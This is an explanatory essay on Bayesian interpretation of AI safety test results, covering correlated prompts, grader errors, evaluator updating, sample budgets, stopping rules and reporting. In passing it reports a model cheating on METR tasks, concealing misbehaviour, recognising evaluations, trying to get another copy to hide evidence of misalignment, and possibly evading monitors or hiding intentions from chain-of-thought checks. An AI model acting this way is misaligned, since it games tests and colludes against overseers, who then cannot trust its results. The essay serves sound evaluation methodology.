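The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The first interval includes neither of the other estimates because it covers only sampling error under one scoring rule. Running more tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle how to count cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem either, since it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that provide the most information.

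METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concludes, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model's software and research abilities are not significantly beyond the state of the art. In Bayesian terms, the time-horizon test was too weak as evidence to move METR far from what other evidence already suggested.

Errors by a grader can have the same effect in a safety test. If the grader misses a random 20% of harmful answers, a true failure rate of 5% will appear as 4%, and an evaluator who knows the miss rate can correct for it. If the grader instead accepts any harmful answer written as fiction, and the system always writes its answers as fiction, the grader will miss every harmful answer. Only this second kind of error contributes to w.

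Contamination means that a model's training included the test material. As with the source code GPT-5.6 Sol extracted, a correct answer may then show only that the model had access to the answer. In a safety test, a model might refuse every published prompt because it was trained on those prompts, yet comply with new requests for the same help. It would then pass on all the published prompts for one reason, and might pass on close paraphrases for the same reason.

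A model can also pass because it recognises the test. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. This supports setting w above zero, but it doesn't show how often recognising a test made the model behave better, so it doesn't provide a value for w.

The faults METR saw were fairly overt, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR finds this somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to evade detection. The argument resembles Salako and Zhao's point that a few failures can rule out a cause that hides them all. But catching obvious misconduct is limited evidence that OpenAI would catch subtle misconduct, and the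 incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment.

The publication process can be a shared cause behind all the results that readers see. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If a developer can stop an unfavourable report, readers have to allow for the reports they never see, however carefully the evaluators worked. METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

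### Evidence that could lower w

With w = 5% and p = 1%, doubling the number of clean samples from 500 to 1,000 raises the factor in favour of safety from 17.8 to just under 20. Halving w while keeping the original 500 samples raises it to 32. To lower w, an evaluator needs evidence that would look different if the shared cause were present.

Suppose a check would detect the shared cause with probability d and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, w becomes:

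w(1 − d) / (1 − wd)

If w starts at 5% and a check that detects half of shared causes finds none, w falls to 2.6% and the limit rises from 20 to 39. With a check that detects 80% of them, w falls to 1.04% and the limit rises to 96.

To check a grader, the evaluator can mix answers she already knows to be harmful into the ones it scores. A grader that misses half of such answers would have only about a one in a million chance of catching 20 out of 20. The planted answers have to resemble what the system would produce, or a grader that misses harmful content in fiction, for example, will still pass the check. To check for contamination, she can compare failure rates on the published prompts and on new ones that the developer has never seen. A much higher rate on the new prompts would suggest that the published ones were no longer a valid test.

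It is harder to rule out that the model recognised the test. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before answering, which an evaluator can search for signs that the model suspects a test. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. A developer that penalised suspicious reasoning could remove it from the text without changing the model's behaviour, and the check would then have a much lower d.

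METR also credits OpenAI with monitoring the model's use inside the company and sharing the incidents it found. Ordinary work gives the model less reason to think it is being tested, so the cause that affects the evaluation may not affect those records. But METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading the monitors. Outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to establish that.

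An evaluator can estimate w more directly by running the whole test on reference models with known flaws and counting how many pass every sample. If she starts with a flat prior on w and the test catches all of k unrelated flaws, her average value for w is 1/(k + 2). The test would have to catch all of 18 such flaws to justify a w of 5%, and all of 98 to justify 1%. The reference models that Sheshadri and colleagues built have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, so catching all of them would lower her average only to about 6%. Like q1, this estimate assumes that the reference models recognise tests as often as the system does.

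Combining different tests can raise the limit much further. If two tests each have a w of 5% and their shared causes are unrelated, an unsafe system has a 0.25% chance of passing both, so two clean results can favour safety by a factor of up to 400. But if a single cause has even a 1% chance of letting it pass both, for example because the model detects that each is a test, the factor can't exceed 100.

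## Checking whether evaluators update too little or too much

An evaluator may know how to account for paraphrases, repeated campaigns and shared causes but still report a belief that doesn't follow from her own numbers. Psychologists and economists have studied such departures from Bayes' rule since the 1960s, mostly with laboratory tasks simple enough to have a right answer.

### Conservatism and prior-biased inference

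The psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues tested people's updating with bags of poker chips. In a typical task, one bag is 70% red and the other 30% red. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws chips one at a time, replacing each one, and asks how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag. After eight red chips and four blue ones, the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)^4, or about 30, so a person who started at even odds should be 97% sure. Edwards's subjects usually moved in the right direction but stopped well short of the Bayesian answer, a pattern he called conservatism.

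Conservatism is different from having a strong prior. A person who starts out nearly certain of the other bag and multiplies her odds by 30 has updated correctly, even if her probability hardly changes. Researchers often describe the error with an exponent c on the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^c

Bayes' rule has c = 1. With c = 0.5, a person treats a likelihood ratio of 30 as if it were about 5.5.

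In a 2019 review, the economist Daniel Benjamin concluded that people do infer too little from such samples on average, especially from large ones, but that they can overreact to weak evidence. Some of the shortfall may come from reluctance to state extreme probabilities, and some may be reasonable, since a subject who suspects that the draws aren't random should update less. So we can't measure c once in a laboratory and use it to correct an evaluator's beliefs about AI tests.

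The exponent c can also depend on whether the evidence agrees with what a person already believes. This is called prior-biased inference. Suppose two evaluators put the chance that a system is unsafe at 80% and 20%. They see one result that should multiply the odds by five and another that should divide them by five, so neither evaluator's estimate should change overall. If each gives full weight to the result she expected and uses c = 0.5 for the other, they end at 90% and 10%, and each might say that the evidence mostly supported her. An evaluator who doubts the grader can have a good reason to discount a surprising result, but she should be able to say what she doubts about the grader.

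### Treating repeated information as new

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people notice that several messages share a source. Their subjects, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated an unknown number and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable signal. One group saw all four signals. The other saw A's signal and its average with each of B's, C's and D's. Because this group knew A's signal, it could work out the other three with simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information.

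In one task the true number was 10, and the first group saw the signals 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw A's signal, 12, and then the average of 12 and each of the other signals, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging these four messages gives 9.88, because A's signal then has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

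In nine of the ten tasks, the groups' answers differed significantly in the direction that double counting predicts. In their appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report scores on a scale where 0 means recovering the signals correctly and 1 means averaging the messages as they stand. The median score in the baseline experiment was 0.68 for the correlated messages and 0.05 for the independent ones. Few people scored near 0.68. Most scored close to 0 or close to 1, so they either corrected for the correlation almost fully or largely ignored it.

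The subjects had passed a quiz on how the computers produced the messages, so they knew about the overlap. Tripling the payments made them spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the error. The error disappeared when there were only two computers and subjects had to work back from only one average. Some of it returned when subjects received more messages based on two computers, although the arithmetic was no harder. When the same people saw both the correlated and the independent versions, the vast majority answered correctly. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people could do the arithmetic, and that the error arises mainly because they don't notice the overlap or think it through.

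An evaluator reading an AI test log has less help than these subjects had. The log may contain hundreds of prompts, and often nobody has told her which ones are related. Showing the results by family next to the raw list might help her, as seeing both versions helped the students, though this extrapolates from a guessing game. The experiment also measured only people's best estimates and not how much more confident they became, which is the more serious danger with paraphrases.

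The subjects' mistakes made their estimates less reliable, because averaging the messages is only as accurate as averaging 2.3 independent signals instead of four. The mistakes didn't push the estimates up or down on average, since A's signal was as likely to be too high as too low. In the task above, the double counters came closer to the true number, so a single good outcome can't show that someone updated correctly.

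### When the two errors cancel

Conservatism makes an evaluator update too little, while correlation neglect makes her update too much when related results point the same way. The same evaluator can do both. Suppose the evaluator from the first example, who gives even odds to failure rates of 10% and 1%, sees 20 clean results. In the table, a conservative evaluator uses c = 0.25, and all wordings of one request pass or fail together.

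| What the 20 prompts are | Correct probability of the higher rate | Conservative, but counts requests | Counts every prompt, not conservative | Counts every prompt and is conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 unrelated requests | 13% | 38% | 13% | 38% |
| 5 requests in 4 wordings each | 38% | 47% | 13% | 38% |
| 1 request in 20 wordings | 48% | 49% | 13% | 38% |

The evaluator who makes both errors gets exactly the right answer with five requests, because she counts four times as many samples as she should and gives each a quarter of its proper weight. This is the same arithmetic as tempering the likelihood, except that she hasn't chosen the exponent to fit the test. Her answer would therefore be too cautious if the 20 samples were unrelated requests, and too confident if they were all wordings of one request.

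Correcting only one of the errors can make her estimate less accurate. If a colleague persuades her to trust the numbers more, her estimate on the five requests falls from 38% to 13%. It rises to 47% if she instead learns to group the prompts but still updates too little.

### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

Evidence about how people update on AI comes mostly from forecasting studies. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject.

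The sceptics and the concerned group spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. The sceptics' median probability of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of even this small convergence came from outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave the policy response to AI as the reason. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

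The participants also forecast how they would react to future evidence. One question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. Based on these forecasts, the answer to this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than the answer to any other question due to resolve by 2030.

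For the pair of opponents with the median result on this question, the effect was small:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the organisation reaches this conclusion | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Probability that it does | 15% | 31.5% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate an expected gap of 21.48 points after the question resolves, about 5% smaller than before. Weighting the two gaps by the pair's combined probability of 22% gives about 21.7 points, which barely changes the conclusion. The gap is expected to narrow because the concerned participant becomes less concerned if the organisation finds nothing. A positive finding would widen the gap.

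However, percentage points are a poor measure of how much someone updates. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, which multiplies the odds by ten, while the concerned participant in the pair above would multiply hers by only about 1.5. If the median participant in each group multiplied their starting odds by ten, they would end at 1% and 77%, much further apart than before, although neither would have ignored the finding.

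The participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some of the concerned group would worry more because it would suggest that dangerous AI was closer, while others would worry less because it would show that evaluators could detect the danger. A sceptic pointed out that a model might only barely have all three abilities. These people would apply different likelihood ratios to the same report, without any of them necessarily making an error. The study recorded what they expected to conclude, and nobody will know whether they follow those forecasts until the question resolves.

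### Forecasts of benchmark results

Benchmark scores allow a quicker comparison between forecasts and results. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It adds that experts and superforecasters had already underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

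A forecast of a score is easier to refute than a belief about ability. According to a comment under the post, apparently from a reader, the problem set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 21. The result shows that the best score was higher than the experts predicted, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would do on other hard problems.

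The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

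That one model covered more than four fifths of the rise the median expert had expected by the end of the year. It passed the public's forecast but not the experts', so we can't yet say the experts' forecast was too low. New models raise the record in jumps, and one early jump doesn't imply that others will follow at the same pace. Some panelists may have answered after METR published the figure.

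The experts' longer-term forecast is harder to reconcile with their short-term one. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, as does going from 3.4 to 8 hours. The median expert expected the first increase within about eight months, but gave even odds of reaching an 8-hour horizon by 2030. These medians imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. Experts may have reasons to expect one, but someone who failed to extrapolate the recent trend would give the same two forecasts.

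To study updating directly, researchers need the same people's beliefs at two times. The 2026 survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Some individual forecasts changed more than these averages, with 15% of the participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

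### Why a small update is hard to interpret

None of these surveys shows by itself that experts update too slowly. Forecasts can be too low because of a poor starting point, even if the forecasters give each new result the right weight. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest slow updating more strongly, since a forecaster who can predict that she will soon raise her estimate should raise it now. But faster general progress could have caused the misses on all four benchmarks, so they aren't four independent mistakes.

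Experts also don't appear to be too certain to learn. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) attributes roughly half the variation in expert forecasts to individual experts' own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. That uncertainty leaves room for new results to change their minds, but the finding doesn't measure how much weight they give those results.

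Evaluators A and B show why the size of an update can't settle the matter. After 25 failures in 500 prompts, three different evaluators could all move from a best guess of 1% to 2.3%:

- B, with a prior worth 1,000 samples, counts 500 independent prompts in full.
- A, with a prior worth 100 samples, knows that the ten wordings of each request almost always pass or fail together, and counts the prompts as about 50.
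- Someone with A's prior has 500 independent prompts but gives them a tenth of their proper weight.

Only the last has made an error. Asking for a range as well as a best guess would tell B apart from the other two, since her posterior standard deviation is 0.39 percentage points and theirs is about 1.2. It wouldn't tell A apart from her conservative colleague, because that requires finding out how related the prompts are.

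### A check before and after the test

Before seeing any results, an evaluator can make her updating visible by writing down her prior, how she thinks the samples are related, and the posterior she would accept for each possible result. Dividing each posterior's odds by her prior odds gives the likelihood ratio she plans to use for that result.

Suppose the undecided evaluator plans to run 20 prompts on a system that is either weak (fails 10% of prompts) or sound (fails 1%). The ratios are calculated on the assumption that the prompts are independent.

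| Result | Chance if weak | Chance if sound | Calculated likelihood ratio | Her planned probability of "weak" | Likelihood ratio this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 12.2% | 81.8% | 0.15 | 30% | 0.43 |
| One failure | 27.0% | 16.5% | 1.6 | 55% | 1.2 |
| Two or more | 60.8% | 1.7% | 36 | 80% | 4.0 |

Her planned posteriors, weighted by how probable she thinks each result is, should average to her prior. With the probabilities implied by the table, they average 51%, which is close enough to her prior of 50%. This check rules out some mistakes, such as planning to become more confident whatever happens. But a plan to stay at 50% after every result would pass too, so she also has to look at the ratios.

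In each row, she plans to shift her log odds by about 40% of the calculated amount. That would be roughly right if the design effect were 2.5, as with five families of four prompts and ρ = 0.5. Her plan is reasonable if she wrote down that the prompts were related in this way. If she wrote that they were independent, she is being conservative, and she has found this out before the result could influence her.

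After the test, the evaluator compares the likelihood ratio she planned to use with the one she used. Suppose the system passes all 20 prompts and she reports a 45% probability that it is weak. Dividing her reported odds by her prior odds gives a ratio of 0.82, but she had planned to use 0.43. Her prior can't explain the change, because the division removes it, and the planned ratio already included the dependence she expected. She may have learned something new from the log, such as that most prompts were paraphrases. If so, she should work out what she would now conclude from two or more failures. If she discounts a clean result because of the paraphrases but would not have discounted a bad one, she needs a reason for treating them differently. Without one, she is probably protecting her prior.

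The same check works for failure rates. An evaluator with a Beta prior of strength s can calculate how many independent samples her new estimate treats the test as worth:

samples counted = s × (new estimate − old estimate) / (observed rate − new estimate)

If A's estimate goes from 1% to 3.3% after she observes 5%, she has updated as if she had about 135 independent samples, which matches the effective sample size when ρ = 0.3. If B's estimate goes from 1% to 2.3%, she has updated as if she had 500. B therefore overreacted, even though her estimate moved less than A's.

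Stated probabilities are rough, and rounding matters most near 0 and 1. A sceptic who writes 0.1% when she means 0.15% lowers her odds by a third. One test is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator habitually updates too little or too much. If she keeps these records over many tests, she can see whether her ratios are usually too close to 1, too far from it, or different for results she likes. She should state a posterior for every outcome directly. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants only for their forecast if an event happened and calculated from it their forecast if the event didn't happen, so their method could not detect inconsistent forecasts.

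## Choosing the next test and reporting to readers with different priors

After one test, an evaluator can spend the rest of her budget on new requests, more wordings of the same requests, another team or a check on the grader. Each reduces a different kind of dependence. She also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to stop, and how to report it to readers who don't share her prior.

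### The best number of samples per family

Suppose a new request costs c_f, because someone has to think of it and check that it is suitable, and each wording costs c_p to write, run and grade. A test with J families of m prompts then costs J × (c_f + m × c_p). With a budget of C, the evaluator can afford J = C / (c_f + m × c_p) families. If v is the variance of a single score, the variance of the measured rate is:

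(v / C) × (c_f + m × c_p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

When she multiplies this out, only two terms depend on m. One is m × c_p × ρ, which grows with m, and the other is c_f × (1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best family size is:

m* = √[(c_f / c_p) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a new request costs as much as 20 prompts and ρ = 0.3, m* is 6.8, or about 7. At these prices, the developer's 50 requests with ten wordings each cost as much as 1,500 prompts. The same money could buy any of these tests:

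| Wordings per request | Requests | Prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| 3 | 65 | 195 | 122 |
| 7 | 55 | 385 | 138 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 135 |
| 20 | 37 | 740 | 110 |
| 100 | 12 | 1,200 | 39 |

The developer's choice of ten was nearly optimal. The last row has more than twice as many prompts but provides less than a third as much information, so a large prompt count can indicate a badly allocated budget.

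The formula comes from medical trials that randomise groups of patients. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* applies it to a study in which each subject costs 60 and each measurement 10, and gets an optimum of 3.74 measurements per subject. Calculated directly, the total cost is 12,180 with one measurement per subject and falls to a minimum of 8,400 with four. With three or five, the total is within 3% of that minimum, so an evaluator doesn't need to match m* exactly.

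Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the same formula for repeated runs of one problem. They gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with two prompt templates and five runs of each. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Repeating a problem was worthwhile only if a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Five runs per problem would have been the best number if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run.

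Zhou and colleagues still recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, because an evaluator can't estimate ρ from a single run per problem. In their data, a pilot on half the problems estimated ρ for the other half with an average error of about 0.1. An error of that size would hardly matter here, since an evaluator who planned for a ρ of 0.2 or 0.4 when the true value was 0.3 would still get an effective sample size within 2% of the best possible. The measured values of ρ may not apply to chatbots in ordinary use, because Zhou and colleagues set most of the models to produce less varied answers than usual.

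Families don't all need the same number of samples. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, with both methods using 1,100 outputs per configuration. To get the same reduction just by sampling more, an evaluator would need about twice as many independent samples.

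### Matching the purchase to the dependence

The formula for m* covers only requests and wordings. The table compares these with other purchases, using the examples from earlier sections.

| Purchase | Dependence it reduces | Effect in the earlier example | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 new requests, ten wordings each | Reliance on a few families | Effective sample size rises from 135 to 270 | Causes shared by every request |
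| Ten more wordings, or more responses per prompt | None; reduces chance variation within a family | Effective sample size rises from 135 to 149 at most | Reliance on the same 50 requests |
| A second clean campaign by an independent team | Blind spots of one team | Doubtful evaluator falls from 53% to 11%, compared with 39% if the same team repeats its work | Causes that affect both teams |
| A second grader | Errors specific to one grader | If this halves w, 500 clean samples favour safety by a factor of 32 instead of 17.8 | Errors that both graders make |
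| Reference models with known flaws | None; measures how often a test misses flaws | Catching 18 of 18 unrelated flaws supports a w of 5% | Flaws unlike those in the reference models |

The best next test depends on what limits the evidence so far. After 500 clean samples, the sceptic who suspected a shared cause still gave an 18.4% probability that the system was unsafe. Another 500 clean samples would lower that only to 16.7%, but a check that can detect half of such causes would lower it to about 11% if it found none.

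A small pilot can show where the variation in scores comes from. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) broke down the variance of a safety score by source, with three AI models grading 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Repeated grading contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of a grader, about 80% of the variance came from the questions, so adding questions was the better use of resources.

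For the safety benchmark, Messing projects that three graders and three versions of the grading prompt would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one grader and one prompt. Nine times as many fully independent samples would cut it by 67%, but an evaluator can't get that reduction by sending more responses to the same grader. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions would reduce the standard error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Averaging the graders' scores doesn't remove the errors they share, and Messing treats accuracy as a separate question that requires answers with known labels.

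### Sampling where the result is uncertain

An evaluator can also use the results so far to choose each new sample. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) model each prompt's pass rate with its own Beta distribution, which they update after each response. They then estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above a chosen threshold, such as 90%. In the "greedy" version of their method, the evaluator samples the next response from the prompt expected to most reduce the uncertainty about this number.

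One of their examples uses 27 web-search questions from the agent benchmark GAIA. In a single run, the agent passed 17 of them. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was six. Most of this drop reflects the stricter standard, since an agent that succeeds on a question 60% of the time will usually pass it in a single run but falls short of 90%. The average pass rates are more comparable, at 63% for the single run and about 54% for the repeated runs. But the stricter standard matters to someone who needs the agent to be reliable on a particular question.

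On GAIA, the greedy method needed 40% to 67% fewer responses than sampling the questions in rotation, for thresholds between 50% and 95%. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests where refusing counts as a pass, it had no significant advantage at a threshold of 95%. Most prompts had refusal rates above that threshold, and both methods used their responses to confirm this. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the greedy method needed 54% to 84% fewer responses.

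As in adaptive red teaming, choosing prompts this way distorts the raw pass rate but doesn't bias a Bayesian update. Longjohn and colleagues assume a fixed set of independent prompts, so their method can't use the result on one paraphrase to predict the result on another, and it may run some of its tests on near-duplicates. They suggest a hierarchical model as future work.

### When to stop

Kaur derives a stopping threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Release has the lower expected cost when:

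P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(safe)

This means that the posterior odds on "unsafe" must be no higher than 1/L. With prior odds of O₀, the likelihood ratio must therefore be no higher than:

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

Suppose a missed danger is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator compares a dangerous failure rate of 1% with an acceptable one of 0.5%. Putting τ into the formula for clean results gives the number of prompts she needs if none fail. The last two columns assume families of ten prompts with ρ = 0.1, which gives a design effect of 1.9.

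| Prior odds on the dangerous rate | τ | Independent prompts | Multiplied by 1.9 | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 | 458 | about 870 | 660 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.01 | 915 | about 1,740 | 1,310 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.001 | 1,372 | about 2,610 | 1,970 |

Multiplying by the design effect is an approximation, and here it gives about a third more prompts than the full model. Each tenfold increase in the prior odds adds the same number of prompts. A wary evaluator whose prior odds are 100 times those of a confident one therefore needs only three times as many prompts here.

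The evaluator shouldn't use these numbers to require that a system pass every prompt, because a system with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% has only a 1% chance of passing 915 independent prompts in a row. She should keep testing until the likelihood ratio reaches τ, counting failures as well as passes. Each failure adds about 139 passes to the number she needs. If the true rate is 0.5%, an undecided evaluator will need about 3,000 prompts on average. This is far more than the number in the table, but an acceptable system will eventually pass the test. A system with the dangerous rate has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a τ of 0.01, even if she tests indefinitely.

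Evaluators can't always reach the threshold by running more prompts. A shared cause limits the evidence from clean results to a factor of 1/w, so the threshold is reachable only if w is below τ. With even prior odds and L = 100, τ is 1%. In that case, an evaluator who puts w at 5% would do better to look for evidence about the shared cause than to run more prompts.

The value of τ depends only on the product of L and O₀. A regulator with L = 1,000 and prior odds of 1 to 10 therefore needs the same evidence as a developer with L = 10 and prior odds of 10 to 1, even though the regulator is more worried about the consequences and the developer has more doubts about the system. If they report only τ, readers can't tell whether they disagree about values or facts, so Kaur recommends reporting L and O₀ as well.

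### What readers need in order to update

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which evaluators would complete for each model and category of harm. They include the unit, the exact counts, ρ, the threshold and the likelihood ratio. A reader with a different prior also needs to know how the failures fall across families and how probable the results are at several failure rates. For the running example, a report might contain the following:

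| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One response to one prompt |
| Samples and failures | 500 samples, 25 failures |
| Families | 50 requests, ten wordings each |
| Failures by family | 7, 5, 4, 2, seven families with 1, and 39 with none |
| Correlation within families | ρ = 0.30, or 0.18 without the worst family |
| Effective sample size | About 135, and at least 50 if requests are independent |
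| 95% interval, clustered | 1.3% to 8.7% |
| Attempts made | One run of all 500 prompts, with none left out |
| Likelihood relative to a 5% failure rate, with ρ = 0.3 | 1%: 0.00005; 2%: 0.016; 3%: 0.19; 8%: 0.40; 10%: 0.075 |
| Posterior from a flat prior | Best guess 5.9%; over 99% chance of a rate above 2% |
| Posterior from A's prior, Beta(1, 99) | Best guess 4.0%; 98% chance of a rate above 2% |
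| Posterior from B's prior, Beta(10, 990) | Best guess 1.7%; 24% chance of a rate above 2% |
| Shared causes | No check of the grader or of test recognition |

A reader whose prior isn't listed can use the likelihoods directly. Suppose she gives a 90% probability to a failure rate of 2% and 10% to a rate of 5%. Multiplying her prior odds of 9 by the likelihood ratio of 0.016 gives odds of 0.14, so her probability for the 2% rate falls to about 13%. If she thinks ρ is higher than 0.3, she can recalculate the likelihoods from the failures by family. The table includes a row on attempts because a report of only the best or worst run would mislead her. She can use her own w in the last row.

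Developers may not want to publish prompts that break their systems, but they can publish every entry in this table without revealing those prompts. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that conference papers state whether they report uncertainty for every numerical safety claim. It also proposes that staff of national AI safety institutes and academics without ties to the laboratories review sensitive material confidentially. These reviewers could check whether the developer grouped the prompts correctly. The paper acknowledges that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the laboratories they would review.

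### How published tests compare

Kaur calculated how well eight widely used test suites could detect that one model fails half as often as another. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the chance of detection ranges from 14.9% with XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% with SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). It is 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 independent prompts per model.

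The suites are better at setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, enough to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5% when the true rate is 1%. None is large enough to do this when the true rate is 0.1%. A model with that rate would still have a 12.2% chance of passing 2,100 prompts without a failure.

These figures depend only on the number of prompts and on assumed failure rates, so they don't rank the suites by quality. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts test for excessive refusals, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. The comparisons also treat the two models' results as unrelated. Running both models on the same prompts could reduce the number of prompts needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts would partly cancel. Using prompts that are related to each other would increase the number needed.

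Kaur's review of developer disclosures covers reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta up to May 2025, so it can't show whether developers have since improved their reporting of counts and dependence.

Evaluators should also state which population of inputs their failure rate describes. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks may still represent deliberate attacks well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

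### Whose priors to include

Evaluators have to choose priors, such as the three in the table above. Long (2025), in *Position*, argues that they should consult the people an AI system affects, especially minority communities, whose experience makes them relevant experts on its harms. A community group may know about failures that developers have never looked for. Its members can say how often they would expect a harmful answer in a set of example outputs, and a statistician can fit a Beta prior to their answers. Long also suggests using the posterior from each round of testing as the prior for the next.

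The objection is that anyone who can choose the prior can choose the answer. In the running example, a developer who wants a best guess below 2% can use a prior with a mean of 1% and a strength of just over 700. A critic who wants a best guess above 7% can use a prior with a mean of 10% and a strength of just over 100. Long identifies other difficulties, including strong assumptions about how a system's outputs relate to its hidden workings and the cost of additional queries, but these don't answer the objection.

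Evaluators can make such manipulation easier to spot by collecting the priors before the test and recording the reasons for each one's strength. A developer who claims a prior worth 700 samples should be able to point to a comparable amount of relevant earlier evidence. The report can also state how strong a prior would have to be to reverse its conclusion, so readers can judge whether anyone has grounds for such a prior. If it includes several groups' priors, readers can see how much the conclusion depends on whom the evaluators consulted.

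Leaving out priors wouldn't remove this freedom, because analysts also choose the grader and the prompts. Messing cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues, which found that a malicious analyst could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects by choosing the language model and prompt used to label the data. Readers can replace a published prior with their own in a few lines of arithmetic, but they need the original responses to replace the grader.
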